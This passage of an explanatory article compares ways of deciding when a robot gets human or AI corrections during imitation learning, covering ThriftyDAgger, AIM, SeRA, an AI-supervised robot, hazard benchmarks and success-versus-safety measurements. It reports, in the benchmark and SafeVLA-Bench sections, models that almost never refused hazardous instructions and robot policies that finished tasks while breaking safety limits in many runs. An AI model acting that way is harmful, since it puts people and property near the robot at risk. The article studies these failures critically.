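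The reports are valuable because they include rare dangers that an operator in a laboratory might never meet. The researchers also rebalanced the types of injury so that common ones wouldn't dominate. But the people in these reports were mostly hurt in everyday life, so the scenarios may include few dangers peculiar to robots, such as a joint that traps a finger. They also leave out damage that doesn't send anyone to the hospital, such as a broken bulb or a worn motor.

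In tests of models from September 2025, three of the largest identified the likely injury in 92.3% of text scenarios on average. They were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of about 74%. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. Given an image and a limit on the robot, even the best existing model chose an object that broke the limit in 38.6% of cases, and the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors. Like the people with the handheld gripper, models evidently have difficulty judging what a particular robot can do. These scores are more than a year old, and newer models may do much better.

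People's ability to recognize hazards also limits the benchmark. Hospital reports inspired the scenarios, but the correct answers come from five human raters, and the researchers removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable but probably removes some of the subtlest hazards. For videos, the agreement threshold was 60%, or three of the five raters. If only one person in five would recognize a certain danger, there is a 94% chance that at least three of five raters would call the video safe on a yes-or-no question. A model that correctly labeled the video dangerous would then lose a point.

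Google's robotics team has since moved toward testing what a model does about a hazard. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that rule-following and yes-or-no questions don't adequately test whether a model understands a hazard. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 that unfold over time.

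Recognizing a hazard doesn't ensure a safe response. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models with strong perception almost never refused hazardous instructions. It also finds that safety tests for robots are still mostly set in simulated households, so a good score may not predict safety in a factory or on a street.

A benchmark also doesn't add corrections to a robot's training data. To collect the missing corrections, a developer could stage one of the benchmark's scenarios with a harmless substitute, tell the operator what to look for, and record the response. For the light bulb, the operator would also need a way to feel or see the grip force, because they can't judge when to step in just from knowing that the bulb is fragile.

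## Letting the robot or an AI model decide when to correct

If operators' attention and judgment leave blind spots in the data, letting the robot or an AI model choose which states get corrections might help. A program doesn't get bored and can apply the same rule all day, but it needs its own estimate of risk. Developers have based this estimate on task outcomes, an expert's past corrections, later versions of the policy, or the general knowledge of a large AI model.

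### Estimating the chance of success

With ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, the robot asks for help if a state is unfamiliar or if it will probably fail from there. The system measures unfamiliarity much like doubt. To predict failure, it learns a function $Q_G(s,a)$ that estimates the policy's chance of reaching the goal, with a small discount for delay. The risk is then

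$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_G(s,a)$$

This estimate is trained on whether the robot reached the goal, so it doesn't depend directly on anyone's sense of danger. After the robot requests help, the operator keeps control until the policy's proposed action is close to the operator's and the risk is below the median for states the policy has visited. The test for returning control is stricter than the test for requesting help, so corrections tend to be long.

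In a simulated task, an arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The trained policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. When the robot had only one of its two reasons for requesting help, the policy succeeded in 49 attempts, regardless of which reason it was.

ThriftyDAgger's policy may have outperformed HG-DAgger's because it trained on more corrections (4,153 steps compared with 1,705), so the comparison doesn't show that the robot chose better moments for correction than the person did. During training, all 83 runs succeeded under HG-DAgger, where the person decided when to intervene, compared with 76 of 86 under ThriftyDAgger. In some of the ten failures, the robot probably asked for help too late or not at all.

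The case for letting the robot decide when to request correction is stronger when one person supervises several robots. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. When the robots used ThriftyDAgger to request help, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and decide when to intervene. Participants using ThriftyDAgger also had time to play a memory game between requests. This is good evidence that requests save attention, but the study measured tasks completed, not the quality of a policy trained on the corrections.

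### Learning when an expert would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* presents AIM, a gate meant to reproduce the expert's decisions about when to intervene. The expert decides when to take over in the first two runs. AIM then trains a score on the corrections, with a target of −1 for the expert's action in each state and +1 for the policy's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. Training also carries high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot requests help when its score is above the 95th percentile for states it has visited.

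The researchers motivate this design with two moments from a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert considered a takeover necessary, but the disagreement measure from EnsembleDAgger stayed below its limit and gave no warning of the safety violation. In the other, a policy with more training was handling a curve correctly, but the same measure would have triggered an unneeded request. These moments show that the measure can both miss a needed takeover and trigger an unneeded request, but two chosen examples can't show how often either error happens.

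In a larger test, each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger's policy reached 58% and HG-DAgger's 61%. The advantage over ThriftyDAgger is fairly convincing, because both policies learned from about the same number of expert actions. HG-DAgger's policy learned from only about 900, compared with AIM's 1,900, because the budget counted the time its expert spent watching. Counting that time is reasonable if the goal is to save people's time, but we can't tell from this test whether AIM chose better states for correction than the expert did.

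In another experiment, the researchers trained new policies using only the corrections that AIM had requested. These did about as well as policies trained on corrections from PVP, a human-gated method, so the learned gate seems to select states that are about as useful as those a human selects.

However, the expert in all these tests was another neural network. It took over whenever its action differed enough from the policy's, so its takeovers followed a fixed rule, without lapses of attention or shifting standards. The results show that a gate can learn such a rule from few examples, but not that it can learn from a person whose takeovers depend on mood, fatigue or trust.

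### Filling in the uncorrected steps

SeRA, the relabeling method by Li and colleagues, leaves the operator in charge of takeovers and works on the steps that nobody corrected. It accepts a new action for an old step only if at least ten later versions of the policy have made proposals that largely agree. If $\tilde a$ is the newest proposal and $a^r$ is what the robot originally did, an action $a$ is acceptable if

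$$\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert\le\lVert a^r-\tilde a\rVert$$

In a simulated three-piece assembly task, success fell from 98.9% to 9.5% when the researchers accepted every proposal without checking for agreement.

On the tomato-picking task, the method with relabeling succeeded in 16 of 20 trials (80%), and the method without it succeeded in 8 (40%). Li and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, which used stretches that the operator had only partly corrected but no relabeled actions, and it succeeded in 12. Relabeling therefore accounts for only half of the improvement, and chance could easily produce a difference of 16 to 12 ($p\approx0.3$). The simulations provide better evidence for relabeling, which raised success on most simulated tasks, though usually by less than five percentage points.

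Li and colleagues warn that several versions of a policy can agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same error. This seems especially likely for a hazard that no operator corrected, since none of the versions would have an example of the right response. Suppose a robot originally gripped a light bulb with a force of 18 N, and the later versions all propose about 17 N. Under the rule above, any force from 16 to 18 N is acceptable, but a safe grip of 6 N isn't. The closer the new proposals are to the original mistake, the smaller the correction the rule allows.

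### An AI model as supervisor

In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present RoboHarness-Zero, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to supervise a robot policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1. GPT-6 Astra typically checks the camera images after every eight seconds of robot motion and judges whether the current step has advanced. If progress has stalled or the robot has moved toward the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra first rewords the instruction. It can take over the arm after two failed attempts at the same step, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object.

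The researchers wrote the rules, but the model decides what counts as progress or an unsafe motion, so its criteria for risk come partly from the researchers and partly from its general training. Stalls, which the rules emphasize, also resemble the cue that best predicted people's takeovers in *Q-OIL*.

On 200 simulated kitchen scenes, supervision by the AI model raised the policy's success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. With supervision, the policy succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone.

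| What went wrong without supervision | Scenes | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 20 | 30.0% |
| Lost track of the order or progress of the steps | 9 | 55.6% |
| Physical failure on a task the policy had completed before | 40 | 55.0% |
| Physical failure on a task the policy had never completed | 10 | 20.0% |
| Unclear | 6 | 33.3% |

The researchers expected choosing targets to be easy for the AI model, but it rescued fewer failures to choose the right target than failures to keep track of the steps. The groups are small, so the ranking could change. Some of the rescues would have happened without the AI model, since 17 of the 85 scenes succeeded when a simple program repeated the original instruction every eight seconds.

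Supervision may also have caused some failures. Of the 115 scenes that the policy had solved alone, 11 failed under the AI model's supervision, and the model had intervened in all 11. In three of them, its corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. But all 11 scenes also failed when the simple program repeated the instruction, as did eight others that the policy had solved alone. The 11 failures may therefore reflect how easily outcomes vary between runs, rather than harm from the interventions.

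Unneeded interventions matter more as a policy improves, because it has more successes to lose. If a policy succeeds in a share $b$ of runs by itself and a supervisor rescues a share $s$ of its failures, supervision breaks even when the share of successes it preserves is

$$r=1-\frac{1-b}{b}\,s$$

At the rescue rate in this experiment, if a policy succeeds 57.5% of the time, the supervisor has to preserve at least 68% of those successes to avoid lowering the overall success rate. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time, the supervisor has to preserve at least 98% of them.

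Shen and colleagues did not retrain the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what the AI model's corrections would teach it. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), AI coding agents look for a policy's failures and write programs that complete the task, and the policy then trains on the successful runs. A program that checks for success therefore strongly influences what enters the data.

### Attention, caution and ignorance

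None of these experiments tested an operator who looked away, waited too long or failed to recognize a hazard. Operators B, C and D from the glass example suggest what might happen. The entries below are inferences from how the systems work.

| System | C looks away | B waits too long | D doesn't recognize the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Asks C if a fall looks likely | May ask sooner, but B chooses the action | May ask, but D chooses the action |
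| AIM | Asks in states like those C corrected before | Tends to learn B's judgment | Has no useful corrections to learn from |
| SeRA | Can propose C's usual correction afterwards | Might propose pulling back sooner | Probably proposes the same mistake |
| RoboHarness-Zero | Checks whether or not C is watching | Uses its own rules | Depends on what the AI model can see and knows |

Lapses are the easiest problem to fix. C corrects most approaches at 12 cm, so a gate like AIM could learn to request help at that distance every time, including when C is looking away, and the request would get C's attention. This works only if C has time to respond. In the Uber crash, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a supervisor that checks every eight seconds could miss the whole event. RoboHarness-Zero also spends 87% of its running time waiting for the AI model's answers.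 The wait does no harm if a simulated kitchen pauses in the meantime, but a real glass could hit the floor before the model answers.

B's high threshold is harder to remove because AIM, like ConformalDAgger, would adapt to B. B's corrections begin at 4 cm, but AIM carries high scores back to earlier steps, with a discount of 1% per step in the driving experiments. Forty steps earlier, the score could still be about two-thirds as high, so the robot might ask for help at 12 cm. If it did, B would keep moving the glass toward the edge, and the robot would learn not to ask there.

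The same would apply to other gates that learn from people. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors the internal features of a vision-language-action model and adjusts the threshold for requesting help to the expert's behavior. When each method received the same number of expert actions, TimelyDAgger trained more successful policies in most settings. Matching the number of actions makes the comparison fairer, and the result supports the idea that timing matters. But if the expert tolerated too much risk, adjusting the threshold to their behavior could build that tolerance into the gate.

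ThriftyDAgger avoids part of this problem because its estimate of success doesn't depend on B's opinion. If the policy usually drops the glass, the robot can ask for help at 12 cm even if B thinks the glass is safe there. Letting the robot decide when to ask can take away the operator's control over which states get labels, but the operator still supplies those labels. When asked, B would steer the glass toward the edge before pulling it back, and the log would record the whole movement as a correction.

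A request might at least prompt D to ask what is wrong. If D still can't see the danger, the robot gets a bad or useless example. An AI model might do better because it could know about hazards D has never encountered. It would still be subject to the sensor limits and the errors in recognizing danger that injury-based benchmarks have found. But it would probably miss different dangers than D does, so the two could be more useful together than either is alone.

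### When success hides harm

An estimate of task success can't detect harm that doesn't stop the robot from completing the task. ThriftyDAgger could therefore miss the risk of hitting a mug in the arm's path to the bin, as the progress model in *Q-OIL* would.

This kind of harm is common in simulation. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rechecked robots' runs for excessive contact force, disturbed objects, tilting that could cause spills, and other problems that the original success tests ignored. One of the policies was Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which RoboHarness-Zero also supervises. It succeeded in 81.9% of runs on 18 kinds of kitchen task, but only 50.1% of all its runs were safe. It completed the task but broke at least one safety limit in 37.7% of runs, so about 46% of its successes were unsafe. In one test in *SafeStage* (2026), 71% of successful runs were unsafe.

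These percentages depend on strict limits. In SafeVLA-Bench, moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm can count as a violation, and on one task every successful run by every policy broke a limit. Some limits may not suit the task, but the results are still strong evidence that reaching the goal is a poor measure of safety.

The main results for RoboHarness-Zero also don't show whether supervision made the robot safer. The AI model can step in when it detects an unsafe motion, but the researchers measured whether runs succeeded, and a run ended as soon as the simulator registered success.

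Adding safety labels can help. Fan and colleagues took 607 pairs of successful runs by $\pi_{0.5}$, matched by starting state, and trained the model to prefer the safer run in each pair. On one set of tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. No operator had to watch for danger, but people had already written limits defining which forces, angles and movements were unacceptable. The labels therefore depended on their judgment, and a hazard nobody had thought to include would have no label.

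### Why developers might keep the human gate

The best reason to let a person decide is that they may know something the robot can't sense. An operator can hear someone coming through a door behind the robot, or remember that the glass on the table belongs to a customer, and the camera images may show neither fact. A gate that uses only the robot's observations can't respond to information missing from them, however well it was trained. The policy may not learn much from such a correction, but the takeover still prevents the accident.

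People also correct better when they have uninterrupted control. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a model for handling deformable objects, keeps the human gate and gives the operator full control during each correction. The operator can steer the robot back to a good state without labeling actions while the policy is partly in charge. Some robot gates make this difficult by switching control back and forth. In the study with three robots, an older gate called SafeDAgger interrupted people about 22 times per session, while people who decided for themselves when to intervene took over about 11 times.

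Robot gating doesn't have to involve frequent switching, however. ThriftyDAgger needed only about eight interventions per session, and participants found it less frustrating than either alternative. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the human gate was tiring because it required watching three robots at once. A developer could also let the robot decide when to ask for help and the operator decide when to give control back, which would keep the robot from interrupting a correction.

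A person can also decide when to correct a robot without a calibrated estimate of risk, which is hard to get right. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested alarms meant to go off when a robot policy seems likely to fail. They set each alarm's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new data, one type of alarm went off in 26.5% of successful runs, while a simpler one, which counted how long the arm had barely moved, went off in about 7%.

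Even the lower false-alarm rate was too high for the response they studied, stopping the robot and starting again. Under their assumptions about the losses and savings, wasted restarts would outweigh the time saved once false alarms occurred in more than 2% to 3.3% of successful runs, even if the detector recognized every failure immediately. None of the alarms they tested on the two stronger policies clearly did better than never intervening.

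Alarms can also come too late. For one policy, the simple alarm caught 88% of failures, but on average it went off at step 133 of 220. A fixed recovery movement could have saved half of the failed runs, but typically only if it started by step 64. These were simulated runs that failed only by running out of time. A skilled person might recover from later states than a fixed movement can, and a real robot might break something much sooner.

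Operators aren't calibrated either, but relying on them lets a developer start collecting corrections without first quantifying danger, which is useful for a new robot with no record of failures. This can work very well with a single robot and an attentive operator, as it did when all 83 training runs succeeded. However, Hoque and colleagues' simulation paused until the person in control pressed a key, so slow steering carried no penalty.

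It may be best to let either the operator or the robot start a correction. The operator could act on things the robot can't sense, and the robot could ask for help when the operator looks away. But an operator who expects the robot to ask may watch less carefully, the kind of complacency the NTSB described in the Uber crash. Before relying on both, a developer would have to measure how many failures the operator still catches when the robot doesn't ask.
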